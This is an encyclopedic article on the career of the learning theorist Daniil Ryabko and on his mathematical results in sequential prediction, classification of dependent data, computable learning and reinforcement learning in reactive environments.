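# Daniil Ryabko: career and work in learning theory

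## Who is Daniil Ryabko, and what does the public record show of the career?

Daniil Ryabko is a researcher in learning theory, the field that studies what a machine can infer from data and how much data it needs. Ryabko took a doctorate at Royal Holloway, University of London, then worked at the research institute IDSIA near Lugano and at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, in Lille. In 2020 Ryabko published a book from a company in Belize. Most of the work concerns data that arrive one observation at a time from an unknown source. The task may be to forecast the next observation, decide what kind of source is producing the data, or choose a good action. In *Learnability in Problems of Sequential Inference*, Ryabko (2011) asks the same "central question" about all of these tasks: "under which assumptions is inference possible?"

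No forecasting rule can succeed against every source of data, so a theorist has to specify which sources a rule is meant to handle. For any rule that forecasts coin tosses, for example, there is a source that always produces the face to which the rule has just given the lower probability, making the forecast wrong by at least a half at every step. Statisticians usually assume that observations are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is a fresh draw from the same distribution, but this is a strong assumption to make about a stock market or a stretch of DNA.

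Ryabko complains that researchers often choose models to suit the available mathematical tools, when they should choose them to suit the application. A model that suits DNA will probably not suit network traffic. The long-term aim is a theory for checking whether a given model permits a solution at all.

### Doctorate and first post

Royal Holloway lists Ryabko as a doctoral student from 2001 to 2005, working on theoretical models for pattern recognition. The thesis, *On the flexibility of theoretical models for pattern recognition* (2005), gives the surname as Riabko and is missing from Daniil Ryabko's main entry in dblp, a large computer-science bibliography. Pattern recognition here means classification, which is guessing an object's label, such as the letter in an image, from labelled examples. The doctoral work allowed the labels to depend on one another in almost any way, as letters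 in a text do.

Two catalogues list different supervisors for Ryabko. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Alexander Gammerman* page includes Ryabko among Gammerman's students. Gammerman headed Royal Holloway's computer science department until 2005 and directed its Computer Learning Research Centre, according to the college's *Alexander Gammerman* page. The Chessprogramming wiki, a hobbyist site with a section of academic family trees, lists Vladimir Vovk as the supervisor instead. Royal Holloway's *Professor Vladimir Vovk* page lists Vovk as co-director of the same centre. Joint supervision would explain the difference, but the wiki is weak evidence for it, so Gammerman is the safer attribution.

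The only dates for the move to Switzerland come from affiliations on papers. *Online Learning of Conditionally I.I.D. Data* (2004) gives the Royal Holloway centre as Ryabko's address. *Pattern Recognition for Conditionally Independent Data* (2006) lists IDSIA (the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence) first and Royal Holloway second. The journal received that paper in July 2005 and published it in May 2006, so Ryabko was at IDSIA by the spring of 2006 and quite possibly in 2005. According to the acknowledgements, the main results date from the doctoral years and a Swiss National Science Foundation grant paid for part of the research, which fits this timing.

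At IDSIA, Ryabko wrote papers with Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general-purpose learning agents. These papers, which dblp dates from 2006 to 2008, deal with forecasting sources whose behaviour changes over time, and with acting well in an environment that may react to all of the agent's past actions. Ryabko and Jürgen Schmidhuber, also of IDSIA, built statistical tests from ordinary file-compression programs. That work came out as a preprint in 2007 and in a journal in 2009.

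Daniil Ryabko's third collaboration, with the information theorist Boris Ryabko, began in 2006, during the time at IDSIA, and ran until 2015, well into the years at Inria. They first worked on steganography, the hiding of messages in harmless-looking data. A steganographic system is "perfect" if data with a message inside have exactly the same probabilities as data without one, so that no statistical test can expose the sender. This can work even when nobody knows the source. For example, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads are equally likely whatever a coin's bias, since each has the probability of heads times the probability of tails. A sender can therefore toss the coin in pairs, leave double heads and double tails alone, and set the order of each mixed pair by the next bit of an encrypted message. As long as the encrypted bits behave like fair tosses, the sequence has the same distribution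 as before. The two later worked on hypothesis tests for time series, removing noise from signals, and the limits of forecasting.

### Inria, the habilitation and Belize

The earliest link to Lille in Ryabko's publication record is the proceedings of the eighth European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning, held in Villeneuve d'Ascq, on the edge of Lille, from 30 June to 3 July 2008. dblp lists Ryabko as an editor, with Sertan Girgin, Manuel Loth, Rémi Munos and Philippe Preux. Editing the proceedings does not prove employment at Inria, so 2008 is only a likely start date for the post there.

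The team was SequeL. CRIStAL, the computer science laboratory in Lille, describes it as a group of about two dozen people working on sequential decisions under uncertainty, that is, how an agent with a goal can learn to act well in an unknown environment.

On 19 December 2011 Ryabko defended a habilitation, a French qualification above the doctorate that allows its holder to direct research, at Université Lille 1. The date also appears in CRIStAL's *Defended habilitations theses* list. Three rapporteurs, who assess the manuscript before the defence, came from outside Lille: Peter Auer of the University of Leoben, Léon Bottou of Microsoft and László Györfi of Budapest. The examiners were Jan Beirlant of Leuven, Max Dauchet of Lille 1, Munos of Inria and Preux of Lille 3. Györfi had co-written the textbook that was Ryabko's source for some of the theorems extended in the doctoral work, and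 Auer, Munos and Preux all published with Ryabko between 2011 and 2016.

The manuscript draws on ten journal papers and twelve selected conference papers. Its main chapters cover forecasting, statistical tests on time series, action in a reactive environment, and classification. Only one section comes from the doctoral thesis.

Ryabko's joint work in Lille went in two directions, one of which was the statistics of time series. With Azadeh Khaleghi, a co-author from 2012 to 2020, Ryabko worked on locating when a source's behaviour changes. Jérémie Mary and Preux joined them to work on clustering, which means grouping recordings that come from the same source. With Mary alone, Ryabko found a way to turn such problems into ordinary classification.

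The other direction was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Ryabko worked with Munos and Odalric-Ambrym Maillard on how an agent should choose among several ways of summarising its past. Ronald Ortner joined that project and also wrote with Ryabko on environments with a continuous range of states. Ryabko, Ortner, Auer and Munos jointly studied "restless bandits", a model of slot machines whose payouts change even while nobody plays them.

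Two more documents place Ryabko in SequeL. Inria's undated *Non-parametric sequential prediction project* page names Ryabko and Peter Grünwald of CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, as principal investigators. Their abstract applies the habilitation's question to forecasting in almost the same words. A profile at CentraleSupélec Alumni lists Ronan Fruit as a doctoral student in the team from December 2015 to December 2018, under Alessandro Lazaric and Ryabko. Fruit wrote the profile in the third year of the doctorate, which suggests that Ryabko's tie to Lille lasted until about 2018.

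By September 2020, Ryabko was listing a different affiliation, Fishlife Research S.A. in Belize City, in *Universal Time-Series Forecasting with Mixture Predictors* (Ryabko, 2020). This affiliation is the only evidence for this stage of the career, and it does not show when Ryabko left Inria or what the position in Belize was.

### The publications

dblp lists 16 journal articles and 37 conference papers between 2004 and 2020. Ryabko is the sole author of 21 of these 53, a high share for a field in which most people publish in groups. Six of the journal articles appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The busiest years were 2012 and 2013, with five conference papers each, in the middle of the Lille period.

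The MaRDI portal's *Daniil Ryabko* page, which takes its entries from a mathematical reviewing database, lists four articles in statistics and probability journals that are missing from the computer-science bibliography. They cover hypothesis testing, signal denoising and a proof that no procedure can tell apart the members of a certain wide family of sources. They bring the total to at least twenty journal articles.

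Ryabko collected the research in two books in a Springer series of short monographs. *Asymptotic Nonparametric Statistical Analysis of Stationary Time Series* (2019, 74 pages) covers the tests and the clustering. The 2020 book (85 pages) covers forecasting. B. L. S. Prakasa Rao, who reviewed it for the database zbMATH in 2022, recommended it to researchers on sequential prediction and pointed to its list of open problems. As of November 2025, the dblp bibliography lists nothing by Ryabko published after 2020. None of the titles it lists concerns AI risk, alignment or governance.

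### The basic concepts, with a coin as the example

A coin that comes up heads with the same unknown probability θ on every toss is enough to explain the vocabulary of this work.

A *process measure* is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations. It gives a probability to every finite string of outcomes and to every event about the sequence as a whole. For the coin, a string of n tosses with k heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. These tosses are i.i.d., but a process measure can also describe dependent tosses, such as a sequence in which the thousandth toss depends on the first.

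*Stationary ergodic* processes lie between these extremes. In a stationary process, a pattern such as heads-heads-tails has the same probability at every position in the sequence. If the process is also ergodic, the frequency of the pattern in one long sequence converges to that probability. A coin that starts with a fair toss and then repeats its previous result with probability 9/10 has both properties, although its tosses are far from independent. Suppose instead that a bag holds two coins, which land heads with probability 1/4 and 3/4, and that one is drawn at random and tossed forever. This process is also stationary, and before the draw each toss has an even chance of heads. But it is not ergodic, because the frequency of heads in any one sequence converges to either 1/4 or 3/4. One cannot tell from a single sequence, however long, that the bag held a second coin.

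A *predictor* is a rule that turns each possible past into probabilities for the next outcome. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives a probability for the whole string, so a predictor is a process measure. Ryabko often uses this fact because it lets one ask the same questions about sources and predictors. For the coin, a classic example is Laplace's rule, which gives heads the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, that is 8/12, or two thirds.

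Laplace's rule is a *mixture* predictor, also called Bayesian. The simplest mixture has a short list of candidates, say coins with biases 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, each with weight 1/3. These weights are the prior. The mixture's probability for a string is the weighted sum of the three coins' probabilities for it, and as the tosses come in, the coins that gave them more probability count for more in the next forecast. After 7 heads in 10 the third coin holds about 68 per cent of the weight, and the forecast for heads is 0.667, by coincidence almost exactly Laplace's. If one spreads the prior evenly over all biases from 0 to 1, the sum becomes an integral. A string x with k heads in n tosses then has probability

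ρ(x) = 1 / ((n + 1) · C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of strings of length n with k heads. Dividing the probability of the string plus one more head by the probability of the string gives Laplace's rule.

A predictor is *consistent* for a class of sources if its error goes to zero as the data grow, whichever source in the class produces the data. For a test, the error is a wrong verdict. Whether Laplace's rule is consistent for coins depends on how error is measured, and Ryabko mostly works with two measures.

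The milder one is *expected average KL divergence*, after Kullback and Leibler. At each step one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the true and the predicted probability of the outcome, then averages over the steps and over the sequences that the source may produce. Logarithms add up along a string, so for a source μ and a predictor ρ the error after n steps is

(1/n) · E log( μ(x) / ρ(x) ),

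where x is the string of the first n outcomes and E is the average under μ. For a coin, all C(n, k) strings with k heads have the same probability, and together they cannot exceed 1, so μ(x) is at most 1/C(n, k). The ratio μ(x)/ρ(x) is then at most n + 1, and the error at most log(n + 1)/n. After 1,000 tosses that is about 0.01 bits per toss, and it goes on shrinking towards zero. By this measure Laplace's rule is consistent for every coin.

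*Total variation* is much stricter. It is the largest gap between the true and predicted probabilities of any event, given the tosses so far, including events that depend on the entire infinite future. One such event is that the long-run frequency of heads equals θ exactly. It has probability 1 under the true coin but 0 under Laplace's mixture, because an even spread over an interval puts no weight on a single point. No finite number of tosses changes this, so the gap stays at 1.

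No predictor can avoid this problem. The events for different values of θ are mutually exclusive, so a predictor can give at most ten of them a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred a probability of 1/100 or more, and so on. It can therefore give positive probability to only countably many of them, but there are uncountably many biases. This is why Ryabko remarks that one cannot predict even an arbitrary i.i.d. coin in total variation. With only three candidate coins, the problem disappears, and their mixture is consistent in both senses.

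So far, a coin has produced the tosses. This is the *realizable* case, in which the source belongs to the assumed class. In the *non-realizable* case, it need not. For example, a person might be calling out heads and tails on a whim. A sensible aim is then to do about as well as the best predictor in the class, which here is the best single value of θ chosen in hindsight. The total shortfall is the *regret*, a term that in reinforcement learning refers to lost reward. The earlier bound for Laplace's rule still holds, because the probability of a string under a coin is at most 1/C(n, k) for every string and every θ, whatever the source. The regret, measured as a sum of logarithms, therefore never exceeds log(n + 1).

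## What did the work at Royal Holloway and IDSIA establish?

In the doctoral work, Ryabko found that several standard classification methods can do without most of the i.i.d. assumption. At IDSIA, Ryabko studied harder settings: learners that have to run on a computer, forecasts for sources with any kind of dependence, and agents whose actions change what they see. Several of the IDSIA results are negative.

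### Classifying dependent data

Handwriting recognition is a classic use of classification, although the letters in a text are clearly not independent: after a "q" one expects a "u". Ryabko explained why the usual methods can work anyway. Labelled objects, here images of letters, are *conditionally i.i.d.* if they meet two conditions:

- Once one knows an object's label, the earlier objects and labels give no further information about the object.
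- The distribution of the objects with a given label does not change over time.

The labels may follow any pattern, random or fixed. So the choice of "u" may depend on the "q" before it, but the shape of the "u" may not. Separate block capitals roughly fit this model, but joined-up handwriting fits less well because the stroke that leads into a letter depends on the letter before. The model also assumes each image has only one correct label.

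Ryabko also requires each label to occur often enough. With two labels, this means that for some δ > 0, the probability that each label makes up at least a share δ of the first n examples tends to 1 as n grows.

The proof compares the dependent data with an i.i.d. sample. Suppose 30 per cent of the first n labels are ones. Given the labels, the objects are independent draws, as they would be in an i.i.d. sample with the same labels. A typical i.i.d. sample in which each label is a one with probability 0.3 has almost the same number of ones, so reordering its examples and changing at most about √(n log n) of them makes its labels match the given ones. If these changes hardly affect a method's error, a property Ryabko calls *tolerance to data*, the method does nearly as well on the dependent data as on i.i.d. data.

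Ryabko verified this property for three kinds of classifier, including nearest-neighbour and partitioning rules. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new object the label of the most similar object seen so far. A partitioning rule divides the space of objects into cells and takes a majority vote in each. As the data grow, the cells shrink, but the number of examples in each still increases. For both rules, the expected error still tends to zero.

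The third method, empirical risk minimisation, picks from a class of rules the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. It too stays consistent if the class can approximate the correct rule and expands slowly enough as data come in. For this method, Ryabko also bounded the error after a finite number of examples. When the class contains the correct rule, the main factor in the bound on the probability of an error above ε is e^(−nε/2) for i.i.d. data and e^(−nδε/16) for conditionally i.i.d. data. If δ is a tenth, the same guarantee requires roughly 80 times as many examples in the conditional case.

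Without tolerance to data, a method can succeed on i.i.d. data and fail completely on dependent data. Suppose that the labels strictly alternate between 0 and 1 and that each object simply equals its label. A perverse rule gives the wrong label whenever it has seen almost equally many zeros and ones, and the right label otherwise. On i.i.d. data such a balance becomes ever less likely, so the rule is consistent, but on the alternating labels it is wrong every time. (Ryabko's bound on the chance of a balance, 2^(1−n), is too small for a fair coin, where the chance falls only like 1/√n. The example works as long as it vanishes.)

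The frequency condition matters even for the nearest-neighbour rule. Suppose the objects are numbers between 0 and 1, labelled 1 if irrational and 0 if rational. If irrational numbers become ever rarer in the data, rational ones accumulate around every point, and the nearest neighbour of a new irrational number is often rational. The rule then keeps mislabelling irrational numbers however much data it has.

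In the habilitation, Ryabko concludes that most algorithms designed for i.i.d. classification provably work in the wider model. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the proofs, which cover simple versions of three methods. The result also shows only that dependence between labels does no harm. The classifiers don't make use of that dependence, so they won't use the "q" to work out that a smudged next letter is a "u".

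### Learners that must be computable

For i.i.d. data, the number of examples a classifier needs depends on the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of the class of rules under consideration. This is the largest number of objects that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, the VC dimension is 1 if each rule assigns 1 to numbers above its threshold and 0 to all others, because such rules can label a single number either way but cannot assign 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. For a given accuracy, the usual bound on the number of examples is linear in the VC dimension.

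In *On computability of pattern recognition problems* (2005), Ryabko asked whether such a bound still holds if the learner must be a computer program. The correct rule is also a program, which labels binary strings of some fixed length. There are so few programs of up to k bits that the VC dimension of this class is at most about k. A learner that need not be a program can pick the shortest program that fits all the examples. For a rule of 100 bits, about 128,000 examples guarantee an error of at most 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and a rule of 200 bits takes twice as many. But no computer can carry out this search in general, because no algorithm can always tell whether a candidate program will ever produce an answer.

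Ryabko proved that no computable function of a rule's program length bounds the number of examples a computable learner needs to learn the rule. For any computable learner and any computable function β, such as 2^k or 2^(2^k), there is a rule of some length k that the learner still gets wrong on more than 5 per cent of objects after more than β(k) examples. This holds even if the learner has unlimited time and memory and the examples are chosen cleverly. In the habilitation, Ryabko strengthened the theorem from one such rule to infinitely many.

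The proof shows that a good learner could be used to build a data compressor that cannot exist. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million binary digits of π, for example, have a very low complexity for their length. Ryabko first shows that no computable compressor can shorten all strings of low complexity. If one could, every string that it failed to shorten would have high complexity. One could then list those strings in order and describe a very long one briefly, say as "number 2^(2^100) on the list". That description would give a short program for a string of high complexity, which is a contradiction.

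Suppose that some computable learner had a computable bound on the number of examples it needs. A string y of m bits can be read as a table of labels, in which the i-th bit is the label of the i-th object. If the complexity of y is low enough, a short program produces the table, and √m examples are enough for the learner to get at least 95 per cent of the labels right. We can then store y as those examples and a list of the learner's mistakes, because the learner can be used to rebuild the rest. In Ryabko's encoding this takes about 0.85m bits, plus terms that are small next to m. This would give us a compressor that shortens every long string of low enough complexity, which cannot exist.

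The number of examples needed is still finite for each k. There are only finitely many rules of up to k bits, so even a learner that just memorises labels eventually does well. For any single k, a programmer with a table of all these rules could build it into a computable learner that meets the linear bound, but no single program can do this for every k. The theorem therefore concerns learners meant to handle all computable rules. It does not affect narrow classes such as thresholds, where a computer can easily find a rule that fits.

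Other researchers have since studied the same obstacle in different forms. In *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, Soloveichik (2008) let the learner decide when it had seen enough examples. A computable learner can then learn every computable rule, but no bound on the number of examples it needs holds for all distributions of the objects. The bound is impossible solely because the learner must be computable.

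In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues added computability to the standard theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner must reach a small error with high probability. In *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022), Sterkenburg distinguished learners with a computable bound on the number of examples they need from those without one. Sterkenburg also constructed a class of finite VC dimension that no computable learner can learn.

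Delle Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, then found the exact condition for computable learning when the learner may output rules from outside the class. The class must have a finite *effective* VC dimension, which means that for some k, an algorithm can take any k + 1 objects and give a labelling of them that no rule in the class produces. They also found a class that computable learners can learn with rules from the class itself, but no computable function bounds the number of examples needed. This resembles Ryabko's explosion, but it occurs within one class as the required accuracy rises.

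Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025), in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, extended the exact condition to any finite number of labels. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) gives a similar dimension for learners that must also withstand small malicious changes to the objects, but a finite dimension is necessary, not sufficient, in that setting.

### When one measure predicts another

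The gap between computable and unrestricted learners is even wider in forecasting. Ryabko points out that an uncomputable predictor can forecast every computable sequence with a number of errors at most linear in the length of the program that generates the sequence. But for any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it errs at every step.

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, set computability aside and asked when one process measure ρ is a good predictor for another, μ. They say that ρ *dominates* μ with coefficients cₙ if

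ρ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ cₙ · μ(x₁…xₙ)

for every string of every length n. The ratio μ/ρ then never exceeds 1/cₙ, so the expected average KL divergence satisfies

(1/n) · E log( μ(x₁…xₙ) / ρ(x₁…xₙ) ) ≤ log(1/cₙ) / n.

The error vanishes whenever cₙ shrinks more slowly than exponentially.

Laplace's rule dominates every coin with cₙ = 1/(n + 1), which gives the earlier bound of about 0.01 bits per toss after 1,000 tosses. The bound is exact for a coin that always lands heads. An equal mixture of three candidates dominates each of them with the constant 1/3, which gives a bound of about 0.0016 bits. If each outcome may depend on the previous three, a generalised Laplace rule has coefficients of order 1/n⁸, so the error is at most roughly 0.08 bits. A predictor that always gives even odds dominates every binary source with cₙ = 2⁻ⁿ, but the resulting bound of one bit per step is too weak to guarantee learning,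 and the predictor in fact never learns anything.

Success on average does not imply success at every step. Suppose that the source produces only ones, and that the predictor gives a one probability 1 except on infinitely many rare steps, where it gives 1/2. If these steps are rare enough, cₙ shrinks as slowly as one likes, yet the forecast is off by 1/2 at each of them. Ryabko and Hutter had shown that dominance is sufficient for good prediction, but left open whether some form of it is necessary.

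They then asked whether a good predictor ρ still predicts well when mixed half and half with an arbitrary measure χ, for instance to combine predictors for two classes of sources. The mixture gives every string at least half the probability that ρ gives it, so its total KL error exceeds that of ρ by at most one bit. Averaged over n steps, that bit becomes negligible as n grows, so if ρ predicts well in expected average KL divergence, the mixture does too.

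Success at every step can be lost when a predictor is mixed with another. Suppose the source again produces only ones, and ρ assigns probability n/(n + 1) to a one at step n, which tends to 1. The other predictor, χ, is perfect except at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where it is badly wrong. Between these steps χ does slightly better than ρ and gains weight. Just before step 65,536 it holds 99.8 per cent of the weight, so at that step the mixture assigns a probability of less than 0.6 per cent to a one, although a one is certain.

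Even when ρ's average error is small, its mixture with χ can predict badly if one measures error by the plain difference between probabilities. For example, ρ might predict a fair coin correctly except on rare steps where it gives heads probability zero. These mistakes barely affect its average error. But the first time heads comes up on such a step, ρ gives the whole sequence probability zero, and from then on the mixture predicts exactly as χ does. In 2011 Ryabko still listed one case as open, that of average KL divergence along almost every individual sequence, without taking the expectation.

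### Acting in an environment that reacts

In the habilitation, Ryabko calls sequence prediction "one of the basic ingredients for constructing intelligent systems". To act well in an unknown environment, an agent must at least predict the relevant parts of it. But the environment's responses depend on the agent's actions, and an agent that explores keeps changing its actions. A commuter who tries one route for a month and then another will see travel times shift even if traffic on both roads stays the same. The agent's data are therefore non-stationary, so it cannot simply use prediction methods that assume a stationary source.

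In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) studied this problem with almost no restriction on the form of dependence. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. A *reactive environment* gives the probabilities of each observation and reward, which may depend on the entire history. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action from the history, and its value is the average reward in the limit of infinitely many steps. A policy is *self-optimizing* for a class of environments if it attains the best possible value in every one of them, so it can be chosen without knowing the environment in advance.

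Their condition, *value-stability*, limits the damage that early mistakes can do. Imagine two people in the same environment. One has acted optimally from the start. The other has spent k steps on arbitrary actions and only then learns how the environment works. In a value-stable environment, the latecomer can from then on earn as much as the first person, up to a loss that grows more slowly than k. Let R* be the first person's expected reward over the n steps after step k, and R the latecomer's actual reward. Then for every ε > 0,

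P( R* − R > d(k) + εn ) ≤ φ(n),

where d(k)/k tends to zero and the φ(n) add up to a finite sum. Both functions may depend on ε, but they must be the same for every history.

For any countable class of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a self-optimizing policy. If the environments involve no chance, it works as follows:

1. Put the environments in a list and take the first one that fits the history as the working hypothesis. Act optimally for it until the average reward is close to its best value.
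2. Find the first environment on the list with a higher best value, and act for a while as if it were the true one.
3. If the higher reward does not appear, discard that environment and try the next. If it does appear, go back to the hypothesis and repeat the comparison with a smaller tolerance, until one of the two fails.
4. If the hypothesis fails, replace it with the next environment that fits.

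Only finitely many environments come before the true one on the list, so the agent eventually settles on the true one or one it cannot distinguish from it. It must keep experimenting because it cannot know when this has happened. Value-stability limits the reward lost to these experiments enough for the average reward to converge to the optimum.

In a random environment, a history seldom rules out a candidate environment outright, so the agent divides the probability of the history under each candidate by its probability under a mixture of all of them. This ratio stays above some positive number for the true environment and tends to zero for an environment that the experiments refute. The construction proves that a self-optimizing policy exists, but it gives no rate of convergence, and the agent needs to know an optimal policy for every environment on the list.

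No such method works when mistakes are irrecoverable. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and its first press decides all future rewards. In one environment, left brings a reward of 1 forever and right brings nothing, and in the other it is the reverse. No policy is optimal in both, because the agent has to press before it has any information. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, showed that under similar conditions an agent can still secure the *worst-case* value, the average reward that remains attainable after any finite history. This guarantee is useful only when some reward remains attainable after even the worst mistakes. In the two-button example, the worst-case value is zero because a wrong first press rules out any later reward.

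Recovery also has to be fast. Suppose an agent moves on a ladder where only the bottom rung gives reward. The environment is value-stable if one move takes the agent from any rung to the bottom, but not if the agent has to climb down one rung at a time. In that case it can still recover, but after k steps up it needs k steps to return, so its loss is proportional to k. For countable classes of environments that are merely *recoverable* in this way, Ryabko and Hutter prove the weaker result that some policy brings the average reward arbitrarily close to the optimum again and again, though the average may drop in between.

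They use a family of environments to show that one cannot relax the theorem's speed requirement. Each environment has two actions, a and b, and a always gives a reward of 1. In the first environment, b never gives a reward. In each of the others, b gives a reward of 2, but only after the agent has played a enough times and then played b more times in a row than it has played a in total. The required number of plays of a differs between environments and can be arbitrarily large. To be sure of finding the higher reward, the agent must therefore keep making runs of b that take up at least half of all its steps so far. In the first environment, these runs repeatedly lower its average reward to 1/2 or less, when it could have had 1.

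Without the first environment, however, the family has a self-optimizing policy, even though none of the remaining environments is value-stable. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It still covers many cases, including prediction, where actions have no effect, and every finite Markov decision process (in which the next response depends only on the current state and the latest action) where some policy keeps returning to every state. It also covers some environments with infinitely many states.

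The restriction to countable classes is harder to remove. Every fixed binary sequence is value-stable when treated as an environment that rewards correct guesses, but for any policy there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. A countable class can include every computable value-stable environment, but not a whole family with a continuous parameter, such as all Markov decision processes of a given size. Ryabko and Hutter said that finding conditions that would lift this restriction was perhaps the main open problem.

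## When can one predictor serve a whole class of sources?

In pure forecasting, where the learner's choices have no effect on the data, Ryabko went on to remove the restriction to countable classes.

Some assumption about the source is still necessary. Against the contrary source, which always produces the outcome the predictor considers less likely, any predictor loses at least one bit per toss. A predictor that always gives even odds loses exactly one bit per toss, so if every source is possible, the safest strategy is to ignore the data. Ryabko therefore fixes a class C of process measures and asks whether some predictor is consistent for every source in C. C can be any class, and its members need no parameters like a coin's bias.

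A weighted mixture of the sources can serve as the predictor for any countable class. If the k-th source on a list has weight wₖ, the mixture dominates it with the constant wₖ, so the total loss on that source never exceeds log(1/wₖ) bits. The sources in an uncountable class can't be listed, so the usual Bayesian approach is to put a prior over the class, as Laplace's rule does over the biases of a coin. This requires a natural way to assign weight to parts of the class, and the statisticians David Freedman and Persi Diaconis had shown that some priors lead to inconsistent predictors.

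### Why a countable mixture is enough

In *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009), Ryabko proved that if some predictor is consistent for every source in a class C, then so is some mixture of countably many members of C. This holds for both expected average KL divergence and total variation. C can be any class of sources, even one that isn't measurable. Measurability is a technical requirement for putting a prior over a class, but it isn't needed here because the mixture is a sum rather than an integral.

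Coins show how a countable subset can stand in for an uncountable class. Give some weight to every coin with a rational bias, and suppose the true bias is the irrational number 1/√2, about 0.7071. Forecasting with the coin of bias 0.7 adds only about 0.00017 bits of loss per toss. If that coin has weight 1/1000, using the mixture adds at most another 10 bits in total, which is negligible over a million tosses. With more data, the lower loss per toss from closer biases such as 0.707 outweighs their fixed loss, so the average error tends to zero. In the same way, a mixture of Markov processes of every finite memory, all with rational parameters, predicts every stationary process. Boris Ryabko had found a predictor for that class in 1988.

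In some classes no source resembles any other, and a different kind of predictor is needed. One example is the class of all binary sequences that have fewer than √n zeros among their first n symbols, for every n, with each sequence treated as a source that produces it with certainty. No source in this class is useful for predicting another, because at the first disagreement it assigns probability zero to the symbol that occurs. Yet a predictor that assigns probability 1/(n + 1) to the symbol 0 at step n is consistent for the whole class, because zeros are rare.

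By the theorem, a countable mixture of these rigid sequences must be consistent. One such mixture includes, for every n, a member of C for each possible beginning of length n. There are finitely many beginnings of each length, so the whole collection is countable. At length 10,000 there are at most about 2^800 of them. If the sequences chosen for that length equally share a total weight of order 1/n², one of them matches the data so far, and the mixture therefore loses at most about 830 bits, or 0.08 bits per step. That sequence may differ from the data at the next symbol, but the collection for the next length contains one that still matches.

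The general proof works similarly, and uses the given predictor ρ to decide which members to pick. For a fixed length n:

1. For each source μ in C, collect the strings to which μ gives at least 1/n of the probability that ρ gives them. Data from μ fall outside this set with probability at most 1/n.
2. Pick the source whose set has the highest probability under ρ. Then pick the one whose set adds the most probability under ρ to the strings already covered, and so on. The additions do not overlap and never increase, so the k-th adds at most 1/k.
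3. Mix the chosen sources with weights proportional to 1/k².

After j picks, the uncovered part of any source μ's set has probability at most about 1/j under ρ. If this part were exponentially unlikely under ρ but still fairly likely under μ, ρ would lose a fixed number of bits per step on μ, which contradicts its consistency. So a number of picks that grows more slowly than exponentially covers nearly everything that μ is likely to produce. On the covered strings, the mixture's probability falls short of ρ's by a factor that also grows more slowly than exponentially, so the extra loss per step tends to zero. Ryabko then mixes the results for all n and adds a component that keeps any string possible under C from getting too little probability.

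The choice of weights affects how well the mixture predicts. Suppose the k-th source produces k zeros and then only ones, and the data are all zeros. Over the first 1,000 steps, the mixture loses about 11 bits if the weights are proportional to 1/k². If the weights are 2⁻ᵏ, it loses 999 bits and never learns to predict the zeros.

### Total variation

In total variation, any positive weights work, and the predictable classes can be described exactly. A measure μ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to ρ if every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ρ. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a proof in 1962 that ρ then predicts μ in total variation, and Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse in 1994. A predictor for C must therefore give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under some source in C.

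Ryabko turned this into a condition on the class alone. Here the distance between two measures is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. A class is *separable* if it has a countable subset with members arbitrarily close to every measure in the class. A predictor in total variation exists exactly when C is separable in this distance. Any mixture of the measures in such a subset, with a positive weight on each, is such a predictor.

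One half of the proof is short. Suppose an event has probability ε > 0 under some source in C. Some member of the countable subset lies within ε/2 of that source, so it gives the event probability at least ε/2. The mixture gives this member positive weight, so it also gives the event positive probability.

Coins fail the test because there are uncountably many biases, and any two coins with different biases are at distance 1. The class of bags that hold coins of bias 1/4 and 3/4 in any proportion is also uncountable, but it passes. The distance between two bags is the difference in their proportions, so the countably many bags with rational proportions come arbitrarily close to every bag in the class.

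For expected average KL divergence, an analogous form of separability is sufficient for prediction but not necessary, as the sequences with few zeros show. As of the 2020 book, Ryabko still knew of no useful condition that was both necessary and sufficient.

### When the data come from outside the class

A forecaster who uses Markov models rarely believes that the data are truly Markov. Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases*, set two other problems beside the realizable one:

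- In the *middle case*, the source may lie outside C, but some member of C predicts it with vanishing error. The predictor's error must then vanish too.
- In the fully non-realizable case, the source may be anything, and the predictor must do as well in the long run as the best member of C, however poor that is.

When error is measured in total variation, a solution to any one of the three problems also solves the other two. This error always converges to either 0 or 1, so there are no predictors to compete with whose limiting error is strictly between 0 and 1.

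In KL divergence the problems differ. A class that shows this contains one source for every binary sequence t. The source follows t at step n with probability 1 − 1/(n + 1), and once it has left t, it tosses a fair coin forever. It is still on t after n steps with probability 1/(n + 1), so it almost surely leaves. Predicting even odds is therefore consistent for every source in the class, which solves the realizable case. But when the source is used to predict t itself, it loses only log(n + 1) bits in total over the first n steps. Every binary sequence thus has a good predictor in the class, and since no single predictor predicts every sequence well, the middle case has no solution.

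If the source instead follows t with probability 2/3 at every step, even odds also solve the middle case, but no predictor now solves the fully non-realizable case. Every predictor loses at least one bit per step on some sequence t, while the member matching t loses only 0.585 bits per step on it.

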